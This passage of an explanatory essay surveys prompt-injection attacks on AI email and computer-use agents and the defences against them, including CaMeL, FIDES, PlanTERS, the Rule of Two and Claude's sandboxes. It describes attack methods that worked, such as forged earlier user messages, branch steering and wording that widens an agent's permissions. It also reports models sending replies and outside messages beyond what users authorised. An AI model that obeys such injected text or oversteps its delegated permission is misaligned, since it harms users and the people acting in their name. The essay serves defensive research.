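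That last exclusion leaves out many real products. The paper's introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences it addresses, but its scope section excludes any classifier that can reject a prompt. The theorem still covers filters that rewrite prompts, but only if they are continuous, and nobody has a strong reason to require that. It also doesn't cover limits on the agent's actions. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved that one such design prevents injections from causing additional leaks, under stated assumptions.

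A different proof, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), does cover filters that refuse. It concerns filters meant to stop a model from producing harmful content, and it uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and follows the request, while a filter that runs much faster cannot tell that the prompt contains a puzzle. If time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, then some models have harmful prompts that evade every filter that runs much faster than the model.

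Ball and colleagues concede that they had to build a contrived model for this. The result shows that such models exist, not that Claude or ChatGPT is one of them. It is still a reason to be wary of filters that use less compute than the models they protect, since the model may be able to interpret something that the filter misses. The result doesn't apply to a rule that an assistant may never email strangers, because software can enforce that rule without interpreting the prompt.

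The trilemma has another limitation when applied to agents. It gives each prompt a single danger score, but whether an email is dangerous often depends on more than its text. An email asking for a copy of a contract is fine if it comes from the client but a problem if it comes from a competitor imitating the client's style.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from this dependence on context. They use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. According to the theory, whether information may be shared depends on the norms of the setting, rather than on a simple division into private and public. For example, the norms of medicine allow a doctor to tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but not to tell the patient's employer.

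Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the receiver, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition that makes the flow acceptable, such as consent or a legal duty. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions. One of their examples is an email that asks an agent to arrange a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The parameters might look like this:

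| Parameter | Question for the agent | In the refund request |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is making the request? | The employee named in the email |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests does it affect? | The company that pays |
| Information type | What does the request involve? | A payment for travel |
| Transmission principle | What makes it acceptable? | The head of department's approval |

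On this view, many prompt injections work by falsifying one of the parameters. An attacker might pose as the developer in an email, which falsifies the sender, or cite a policy that doesn't exist, which falsifies the transmission principle. An attacker can also leave all five parameters accurate and manipulate the agent's judgement of what the user would want, for example by claiming that an important client will leave unless somebody confirms a meeting today.

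This diagnosis differs from David C's, which concerns instructions mixed with data. The sentence about the head of department is a claim about the world, not an instruction, and a model that never obeyed a stranger could still believe it. If developers stop the agent from relying on anything in an email, it will ignore real approvals too.

### A true approval and a forged one

The impossibility argument follows from this example. Suppose that in one case the head of department really approved the refund, and in the other an attacker made the approval up. The agent should pay in the first case and refuse in the second, but the two emails are the same word for word, and so is everything else the agent can see.

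The agent's decision can depend only on what it sees, plus chance. Since it sees the same thing in both cases, it pays with the same probability *p* in both. When the approval is real, it wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p*. When the approval is forged, it wrongly pays with probability *p*. The two error rates add up to

(1 − *p*) + *p* = 1.

An agent with *p* = 0.05 pays only 5% of forged requests, but it also rejects 95% of real ones. An agent with *p* = 0.95 pays 95% of both. Which is better depends on how common forgeries are and how much harm each error does, but no value of *p* makes both errors rare.

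A more intelligent model wouldn't help, because the missing fact isn't in the text. The derivation also doesn't depend on anything specific to language models, so a human clerk with the same email and no way to check it would face the same trade-off. Companies have long dealt with forged approvals, mostly by not letting clerks rely on the message alone.

The theorem therefore assumes a pair of cases that look identical, and it doesn't show that such pairs always exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a stronger claim in their abstract, that an adversary can always construct a context in which a blocked action looks legitimate. They argue that attackers can invent endless stories, while each way of checking covers only some of them. This argument is plausible for a general assistant with many tools, but much less convincing for a single action that a company has decided to control.

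Suppose the head of department records approvals in the finance system, and only the head's account can create a record. Before paying a refund, the software checks for a record of its approval. Real approvals have a record and forged ones don't, so the agent can distinguish them without relying on what the email says. It can then pay every approved refund and refuse every forged request. An attacker would now need to break into the head's account, which is a conventional security problem.

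Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention checks of this kind, including cryptographic proof of who sent a message, comparison with outside records, and asking the user. Asking works especially well when the claim is about the user's own permission, because users generally know what they have allowed. It also gives the agent an option besides acting and refusing, though it takes the user's time.

Imperfect checks can still help a great deal. Let *d* be the total variation distance between what the agent sees in the two cases, which is the largest difference in probability that any test on its observations could reveal. It is 0 if the cases look identical and 1 if the agent can always tell them apart. The probabilities of acting in the two cases can differ by at most *d*, so the error rates add up to at least 1 − *d*. If every real approval has a valid digital signature and attackers obtain one for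 2% of their forgeries, *d* is 0.98, and the error rates can add up to as little as 2%. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) uses the same distance in an impossibility proof about what happens inside a model, and excludes systems in which separate software authorises actions.

Even after every identity check, an assistant cannot tell some honest messages from dishonest ones. A signature proves who wrote an email but not that the writer is honest. If a verified business partner says that a client is about to leave, the assistant may have no record to check the claim against. So verification is most useful for establishing things such as whether somebody gave permission, and least useful for judging what would be best for the user.

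### Emails that claim permission

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also ran experiments, which are better evidence of how current agents fail than of whether failure is unavoidable. For one experiment, they generated 4,200 pairs of realistic business emails that were identical within each pair except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply. In the other, it was neutral, saying for example that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Neither version contained the usual vocabulary of prompt injection.

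They ran all 8,400 emails through Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two Meta classifiers that detect injections. They scored each classifier by the chance that it rates a random email claiming permission as more suspicious than a random neutral one. Guessing would score 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

The classifiers were clearly not trained to detect claims of permission. Somebody could probably train one to detect them, since the two versions differ in wording. But its only input would still be the email, and a claim of permission reads the same whether it is true or false. To catch the false ones, a defence has to compare the email with what the user has allowed.

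The next test gave the emails to an assistant that could send replies. When the user asked it to reply, the open model Llama 3.3 70B did so more than 97% of the time. When the user asked only for a summary, it should have sent nothing, but it replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The false claim added only a little to Llama's strong tendency to reply without being asked.

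SecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, sending replies to 88.2% and 85.1% of the same emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught it to resist certain patterns of text rather than to consider who had authorised what. On 4,300 older injections written by people, neither model sent anything, but Llama warned the user about 89.8% of them and SecAlign about only 54.6%. This is evidence against one training method, tested on one model, and doesn't show that training in general makes agents less careful.

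### An attacker who can revise

In the paper, researchers tested an adaptive attack on an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In this kind of attack, the attacker revises each email after seeing how the assistant responded. The researchers picked 150 scenarios in which the user had asked only to read or summarise emails. With the original, unrevised emails, the assistant sent an unauthorised reply in one scenario (0.67%).

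They then had another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the emails. Each scenario got three separate runs of up to 15 emails, and a third model explained after each attempt what had gone wrong. The assistant now sent an unauthorised reply in 145 of the 150 scenarios, or 96.7%. The first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so repeated attempts explain only part of the increase. Most of it came from more effective lies, and the successful emails usually included a forged earlier message from the user. The assistant had attributed the original claims to the sender, but it treated the forged message as the user's own words.

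The best emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models. They succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with 8.0% for the original emails, 89.3% against GPT-5.2, compared with 32.7%, and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 49.7%. A test with a fixed set of emails would have badly overstated how safe these three models were, though newer models have since replaced them.

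Several features of the setup made the attacker's job easier. The assistant was instructed to send replies it thought appropriate without asking the user. It could see only one email and its only tool was for sending, so it couldn't check the user's sent mail for the forged message. A real inbox assistant often could, and the forgery would then fail unless the attacker had got into the mailbox. The attack also counted as successful if the assistant sent any email. In the example the paper describes in full, the assistant confirmed that a team had attended a training course. This was an unauthorised statement in the user's name rather than a theft of private data, though such a statement could be serious in a contract negotiation.

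The software could have stopped all 145 attacks with a simple rule: when the user asks for a summary, withhold the sending tool until the user asks for a reply. This rule would also block an automatic confirmation that the user really had told a colleague to expect, but for most people that seems a small loss.

In another version of the test, the attacker was supposed to persuade the assistant honestly, without inventing permission. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its success rate reached 79.0% against GPT-5.2, even though the assistant's instructions now told it to check with the user when in doubt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give little weight to the number because the attacking model often invented permission anyway.

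### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents also exceeded their permission when nobody was trying to trick them. In 300 scenarios, a user casually let the assistant handle one kind of request from a colleague, such as creating tasks, and the colleague later asked for something outside that permission. With no earlier requests to learn from, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these out-of-scope requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After the assistant had seen one to ten permitted requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The models still did at least 93% of the permitted work, so they weren't simply refusing more requests of every kind. However, an attacker who could write some of that history might use it to widen what the assistant treats as normal.

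The last experiment tested what happens when the user states a limit outright. Each of 100 scenarios had an email from a colleague with two requests, one the user had authorised and one that involved writing to somebody outside the organisation. In one scenario, a paralegal asks the chief lawyer's assistant to update the status of a case and to tell an outside law firm that the company accepts a contract term. The assistant should update the status and leave the acceptance to the lawyer.

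When the user described only what the assistant was allowed to do, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. The researchers then added a sentence requiring the user's approval for outside communication. Violations fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

That is a large improvement for one sentence, and it suggests many of the earlier errors came from vague permission. But zero violations in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and these emails contained no forged approvals. The sentence is also only text in the prompt, so the model has to notice and apply it, and GPT-5.2 failed to do so about one time in eight. Mail software that held every message to an outside address until the user approved it would have enforced the same limit on all three models.

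## The view that boundaries in ordinary software give real security

Mail software that holds outgoing messages for the user's approval works equally well however easily the model is fooled. People who favour boundaries want the same to be true of the rest of the agent. They mostly accept what Willison and David C believe about language models. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both agents and defences rely on current models. They instead ask which useful agents developers can build if they assume that a stranger's text will sometimes fool the model.

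### At most two of three properties

The simplest proposal is a rule that a developer can check on paper. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and allows an agent at most two of them in one session:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A session lasts as long as the model keeps working from the same text, and a new one starts with a clean prompt. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must be supervised through human approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

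Meta's list resembles Willison's trifecta, which Meta credits, but item C is broader. Willison counts only ways to send data out, while Meta also counts changes such as deleting a file or editing a document. The attack on Copilot for Word altered documents without sending any data out, so it falls outside the trifecta but breaks Meta's rule.

Meta's example is an inbox assistant. It could read mail only from trusted senders such as close friends, which removes A. It could work in a test environment with no real mail, which removes B but doesn't help people manage their actual inboxes. Or it could read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which removes C. Most users would probably choose the limit on sending, because an assistant that ignores strangers misses much of what arrives. Reading only trusted senders isn't completely safe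 either, since a friend may forward a stranger's email or lose control of an account.

The developer also has to block less obvious ways for private data to leak. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests that the software refuse to open web addresses the agent has put together itself, since those could contain private data. An agent can also change its configuration partway through its work. It might browse the web without access to private data, then get access to internal files once the software has permanently switched off communication.

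Meta doesn't claim that an agent with only two of the properties is harmless. An agent that follows the rule can still make mistakes, misinform its user, or act on an approval the user gave without checking the request.

### Dropping to the stranger's level

David C quotes a rule that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so the limits change as the agent works. He reasons that nobody would give a random outsider access to privileged tools, so a model reading an outsider's email shouldn't have access either.

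In the inbox assistant's errand about the tax deadline, the prompt at first contains only trusted text, and the assistant has all its tools. Then the mailbox search returns six emails, one of them from a stranger. A stranger can do nothing to the user's mailbox except send it email, so the software withdraws every tool that does more than that. The assistant can no longer open the tax office's website or reply to the accountant.

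The rule blocks the user's task as well as the attack. Because everything goes into one prompt, a single email from a stranger lowers the whole assistant's privileges. Developers can avoid this by having one model read the email and another decide what to do.

### One model to read and another to act

Willison proposed this split in 2023 and called it the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them without exposing their contents to the privileged model.

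For example, the user might ask the assistant to send their dentist's new address to their partner. The quarantined model finds the address in the dentist's email, and the software stores it under the name ADDRESS. The privileged model then requests a message to the partner containing ADDRESS, and the software fills in the text when it sends the message. A malicious email could make the address wrong, but it could not make the privileged model forward the inbox, because that model never reads the email.

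Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs of this sort. All follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. This is how each might work for an inbox:

| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What a malicious email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A model turns the user's request into one of a few fixed commands, such as archiving newsletters, and never sees the results | Nothing through the model |
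| Plan, then execute | A model lists its tool calls before it reads any mail | Change the text that those calls contain |
| Map and reduce | A separate model call answers one narrow question about each email, and software combines the answers | Get a false answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model acts on values that it cannot read | Corrupt those values |
| Code, then execute | A model writes a program, which software then runs on the mail | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
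| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's words from the prompt once the model has turned them into a search | Influence the model when it reads the search results |

Context minimisation mainly addresses a different threat, in which the user pastes in text that contains an attack. The map-and-reduce pattern can leave an attacker with little to gain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If a separate model call answers yes or no for each file, the worst a malicious file can do is be wrongly counted as an invoice, which could have happened with a fake invoice anyway.

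These designs deliberately prevent the agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks, but some restrict it more than others. An assistant with only an action selector is hardly an agent, while one that writes programs can still do a good deal.

### CaMeL, from request to policy check

CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes the dual-model idea furthest. Given the request about the tax deadline, its privileged model might write a program like this, where `ask` calls the quarantined model:

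```
email = find_email(sender=ACCOUNTANT, topic="tax deadline")
page  = open_page(TAX_OFFICE)
date  = ask("Which deadline applies?", email, page)
reply = ask("Write a short reply giving this date", email, date)
send(to=ACCOUNTANT, text=reply)
```

1. The privileged model writes the whole program from the user's request. It has seen no emails or web pages, so no stranger has had a chance to influence it.
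2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the accountant's message as `email`, and the privileged model never sees what that contains.
3. At each `ask`, the quarantined model reads the text it receives and returns an answer. It cannot call tools or change the program.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The reply inherits restrictions from everything that went into it.
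5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy for that tool. A policy for `send` could require that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message. The accountant may read their own email and anyone may read the tax office's page, so the reply goes out.

The web lookup can no longer leak data, because the program fixes the address before anything reads the mail. Someone who has tampered with the page can change the date or the wording of the reply, but cannot add a second `send` or fetch a password-reset email that the program never asks for.

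The labels matter more when the program handles more data. Suppose the user had asked for a reply to the accountant based on the whole inbox, and a stranger's email caused the quarantined model to include a bank balance. The accountant isn't permitted to read the bank's email, so the reply would fail the policy check. The software could then ask the user whether to send it.

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat accounts, with attacks hidden in the data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for CaMeL, which completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, but no injection succeeded within its threat model.

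That is a small loss of utility for a strong guarantee, but the threat model excludes attacks that only change text, such as an email that produces a misleading summary. CaMeL's designers also showed that it can leak information through side channels. For example, if a program acts differently depending on whether a private value is high or low, an outsider who can see what the program did learns something about the value, even if no message contains it.

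### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL commits to a program in advance, whereas Microsoft's FIDES lets the planning model choose one step at a time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES. Information-flow control means labelling data and using the labels to restrict where it may go.

FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. Data that combines several pieces is untrusted if any of them was, and only people who could read all of them may read it. If the user and the accountant may read one email, and the user and the bank may read another, the permitted readers of a summary of both are

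{user, accountant} ∩ {user, bank} = {user}.

The software can then enforce two policies:

- **Trusted action.** A consequential tool call goes ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of tool or its arguments.
- **Permitted flow.** A call that sends data to a set of recipients *R* goes ahead only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of people allowed to read the data.

If a developer enforces only the permitted-flow policy, a stranger could still make the assistant send the accountant a rude message, but no private data could reach the wrong person. With only the trusted-action policy, the assistant might send private data to someone new, but only because the user's request led it to. A developer who needs strong protection would enforce both.

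In an ordinary agent, the first email from a stranger makes the whole prompt untrusted, and the trusted-action policy then blocks every consequential call. This applies the rule about dropping privileges in a form that software can enforce. FIDES avoids most of this blocking by hiding data. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the prompt's, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the prompt stays trusted. The model can then choose to send the accountant a summary it hasn't read, and the developer can write a policy that allows untrusted text in the body of a message but doesn't let it determine the recipient.

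Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from the mail. If the user asks the assistant to add any meeting requests to the calendar, the next step depends on whether the mail contains one. FIDES can ask an isolated model and have software restrict the answer to yes or no. A stranger can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into one bit. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into a fixed format, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model. Many such answers could add up to a lot of information, so the policy has to account for how often the agent asks.

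Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, not counting cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Another 21 succeeded against FIDES, because the planning model could still read the contents of its variables. With policy checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent.

The checks had a large effect on utility. These are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack:

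| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Some of the losses were intended, because several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. Others came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

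The score of zero successful attacks is less impressive than it looks, because the attacks were a fixed set and Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that any of them used. A company that deploys an inbox assistant has no such list and must work out which fields an outsider can write to. But if the labels are right, the protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the attack is.

FIDES also tracks only the data that goes into a call, not what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice to make it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require blocking almost every publicly visible action once the agent has read anything private.

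### PlanTERS and the agent that never obeys strangers

A useful assistant often discloses private data on purpose. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger could get the calendar by requesting a meeting, or by sending an email that hides an instruction to share it. In the second case the assistant has obeyed an injection, but the stranger has learned nothing that a meeting request wouldn't have revealed. If the injection also gets the stranger a password-reset code, it has leaked data that Alice never allowed the assistant to share.

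PlanTERS, the framework Dongol published in November 2026, makes this distinction precise by comparing two agents. Both follow the same fixed plan, and the same trusted software, called the monitor, allows or blocks their tool calls. The real agent's model may obey instructions in untrusted text, while the reference agent's model never does.

An agent leaks the difference between two possible secrets, *s*₁ and *s*₂, if an attacker who sends the same content in both cases sees different results. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every *s*₁ and *s*₂,

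Leak(real agent, *s*₁, *s*₂) ⇒ Leak(reference agent, *s*₁, *s*₂).

The attacker may need to send the reference agent different emails to tell the secrets apart. Sending the calendar is therefore acceptable, because a real meeting request would have led the reference agent to reveal it too. No email makes the reference agent send the reset code, so revealing that code counts against the real agent.

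The central theorem is about a fence, which withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. Every plan is relatively secure if the fence permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. This supports dropping privileges, at least as a defense against leaks. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

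Security depends on when a restriction takes effect. An agent that reads a stranger's email and then a secret can leak the secret if it still has its sending tool. Giving up the tool just before reading the secret isn't safe either, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session. Approvals can also fail because of timing. If Alice approves the use of the sending tool, an injected message can use up her approval before her own reply goes out, so the monitor should tie her approval to the exact message.

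Dongol also models a dual-model agent with labels like CaMeL's. It is secure whatever the quarantined model does, but in this example the monitor also blocks the honest reply. Another version leaks even though every message passes the check. Its plan sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, which an attacker can make depend on the user's private notes. Both numbers are public, but which one is sent reveals something about the notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this, which Dongol leaves for future work.

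Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified the theory and all the case studies, about 31,600 lines. The case studies include verdicts on 25 small example agents, some secure and some not. Claude models helped generate the proofs, but Isabelle's checking makes an error in them very unlikely. Isabelle can't check whether a real product matches the formal model. For a product to match, every tool call must go through the monitor, outsiders must not be able to see refused calls, and a new session must clear everything retained from untrusted content, among other conditions.

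The basic definition can also count a large leak as secure. Suppose the reference agent lets a stranger guess a PIN once and replies that the guess is right or wrong. A guess can tell any two PINs apart, because the stranger can guess one of them. An injection that reveals the whole PIN therefore distinguishes no two PINs that a guess couldn't, so it counts as secure, even though a single guess would almost always reveal very little. Dongol points this out and gives a stronger definition, which fixes the reference agent's input without regard to the secret. The fence also satisfies the stronger definition.

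The biggest restriction is that PlanTERS needs a fixed plan to compare the agent's behavior with. This excludes agents that choose each step after reading the last result, including coding agents that work in the loop Bolin describes and most other general assistants. PlanTERS also doesn't cover attacks that cause damage without leaking anything, or tools whose reply depends on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. Since a monitor that blocks everything is relatively secure, developers have to measure utility separately.

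### Misleading an agent that keeps to its plan

A fixed plan controls what an agent does but not whether its information is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that plans to read today's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change who receives the email, but it can change the schedule in it.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a program with branches for whatever might appear there. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

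Instructions on the screen could not add steps to the program, but a misleading image could make the agent take the wrong branch. For example, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement led it to an attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They point out that policies are hard to write for these agents because a click at some point on the screen lacks the clear meaning of a request to send an email. They expect any check on such clicks to catch attacks only some of the time.

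Software can still limit the consequences of an agent's mistake. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a system that allows network traffic only to websites derived from the user's request and the deployment's policy. The system also checks network requests against the branch the agent is following. A deceived agent could then click on the fake notice without reaching the attacker's site.

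With the inbox assistant, the equivalent failure is a wrong tax deadline. A policy can require that the date come from the tax office's page, but it can't check whether the quarantined model read the page correctly. Defenders of boundaries can argue that the damage stays within what the plan allows, and that the same page could mislead a person. That argument is convincing when the plan ends with a reply to an accountant, but less convincing when it ends with a payment.

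### Who writes the policies?

A policy check blocks only what the policy forbids, and someone has to write a policy for every tool. *MetaPI* (2026), which presents a method of building prompt injection benchmarks, tested CaMeL with its default policy of allowing every call. The fixed plan still protected the agent, but the labels could not block any call.

Even a carefully written policy can be too strict for one task and too loose for another. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) discusses a CaMeL policy for sending money, which requires that the recipient come from the user's request and be allowed to see all the details of the payment. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy blocks the payment because the account number comes from the bill. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers, the agent may look up the price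 online. A malicious page could inflate that price, and the policy would still allow the payment because it restricts only the recipient.

The labels can also mark untrusted data as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues note that most systems trust everything the user enters, although users paste in text from elsewhere. They also report that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

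The work is manageable for a product with a few well-defined tools. An inbox assistant mostly searches, reads, drafts and sends, and its developer can write those policies once for all users. The work is much harder for a coding agent that can run any command. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and a system called Progent to an agent that types free-form commands, and neither adaptation measurably improved security. The paper limits this conclusion to its own versions, which were not full implementations.

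### Attackers who know about the boundary

Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions, which a language model writes for the task and can update as the agent works. This saves developers from writing every policy by hand, but attackers can try to manipulate the model into allowing harmful tool calls. Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for feeding unrestricted text from the agent's environment to the model that updates the permissions.

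Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle, tested this weakness in June 2026. They argue that researchers have mostly tested boundaries on fixed sets of attacks, a method that had made many model-level defences look strong until attackers adapted to them. They ran Progent on part of AgentDojo, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to act as the agent and to write the permissions. Their adaptive attack described the harmful action as a routine step that was already authorised, to get the model to add it to the permissions.

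Without a defence, attackers reached their goal in 25.8% of the combinations of task and attack, averaged over three kinds of account. Progent reduced this to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, succeeding in 2.6%. Progent also lowered the average share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task.

This experiment is encouraging but weak evidence. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. No attack succeeded in the office accounts even without a defence, so the comparison depends on the banking and chat tasks. The researchers did not test CaMeL or FIDES, or an attack that uses only actions the agent is already allowed to take. A better reason for confidence is that a boundary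 with fixed rules doesn't rely on a model that an attacker could manipulate.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo's choice of tasks also makes these designs look better than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a result. For example, an agent that has to pay the bill in a named file can plan from the start to read the file and then send the money.

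Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 shopping, software and everyday tasks, all of which require replanning. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and each includes helpful instructions from a third party, such as a notice to log in before paying. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks. Progent also did much worse, because it is hard to assign the right permissions when there are many tools. They conclude that almost all existing defences either leave agents too exposed or block too much legitimate work.

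Some plans fail even without an attacker. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and finds that the service has moved to a new address. An agent with a fixed plan would keep trying the old address. A planner could add a branch for this, but not for everything that might go wrong when an agent debugs a program, where each repair changes the results of the next test.

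Xiang and colleagues therefore argue that agents must be able to revise both their plans and their policies, and that models will have to judge some of the revisions. They want software to restrict what these models see and decide. For example, a model might receive a structured description of a proposed change to the plan, but not the web page that prompted it. When the user's wishes are unclear, the agent should ask. They admit that this approach rules out a complete formal guarantee, and aim instead to make easy attacks fail and successful ones require a lot of resources.

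*Twin Agent* (2026) describes one such compromise. An exploring agent reads the untrusted material and passes only short hints to a second agent, which does the work. A developer can allow longer hints for more utility or shorter ones for more security. On three benchmarks, the design kept much of the original agent's utility and substantially reduced attack success rates. But a hint can still mislead the second agent, and the researchers acknowledge that a stronger attack might succeed.

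## How boundaries have held up in products, and what they cost

A benchmark gives an agent a fixed set of tools, but a commercial product has to work with people's computers and accounts, and its developers keep adding features. In its May 2026 report on how it contains Claude, Anthropic describes the boundaries around three products and several ways outsiders and its own testers got past them. These boundaries mostly rely on tools that engineers developed long before AI agents to confine untrusted programs. Unlike CaMeL, they don't fix a plan in advance.

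### Sandboxes, virtual machines and network rules

A program opens files and network connections by sending requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A process sandbox is a set of rules that makes the kernel block some of these requests. A virtual machine goes further and simulates a whole computer, with its own kernel and files, so a program inside it can't access the rest of the real computer. Outgoing traffic usually needs a separate control, a proxy that receives every network request and forwards only those to approved destinations.

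Claude's chat service, claude.ai, runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container, an isolated environment whose files disappear after the session. An attacker who took over the container would gain very little. Claude can't do much there either, because it has no lasting workspace and can't see the files on the user's computer.

Claude Code needs those files, so it runs on the developer's own machine. At first it asked permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic later added a process sandbox in which Claude can read files, write only inside the project folder, and use the network only if the user allows it. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, making the product more convenient as well as safer. But because Claude can still read widely, preventing leaks depends mostly on the network rule. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to restrict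 each command, and a persuasive injection or a careless approval can let a command run without the restrictions.

Some protections also started too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let a malicious project run code on a developer's computer before Claude Code had asked whether to trust the project's folder. Anthropic fixed this by ignoring the project's settings until the user has agreed. Dongol's proofs show that, for agents in general, a restriction may protect nothing if it takes effect too late.

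Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a command is dangerous, so it uses a virtual machine that can access only a settings folder and the folder the user has chosen. Users can make a folder read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them.

Originally the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception. This was a clean design, but Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside, so that only the code Claude executes still runs in the virtual machine. It says this reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still controls that code's access to files and the network. Anthropic also moved locally installed connectors outside, where they run like any other software the user installs.

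The isolation also makes it harder for companies to monitor Claude. Many of them run security software that tracks every program on an employee's computer, but this software can't track what happens inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs of what Claude did, but only afterwards.

### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

Cowork's strongest protection is simple. The user's passwords and access keys stay in the real computer's keychain, and the virtual machine gets only a token with limited rights that lasts for one session. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine might steal that token but not the keys. The token gives much less access, and an administrator can cancel it without affecting the user's own login.

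An inbox assistant can work the same way. The mail software keeps the password, logs in, and passes the model only the results of its searches. Someone who takes control of the assistant can misuse the mailbox for as long as the session lasts, but can't get the password and use it to log in later.

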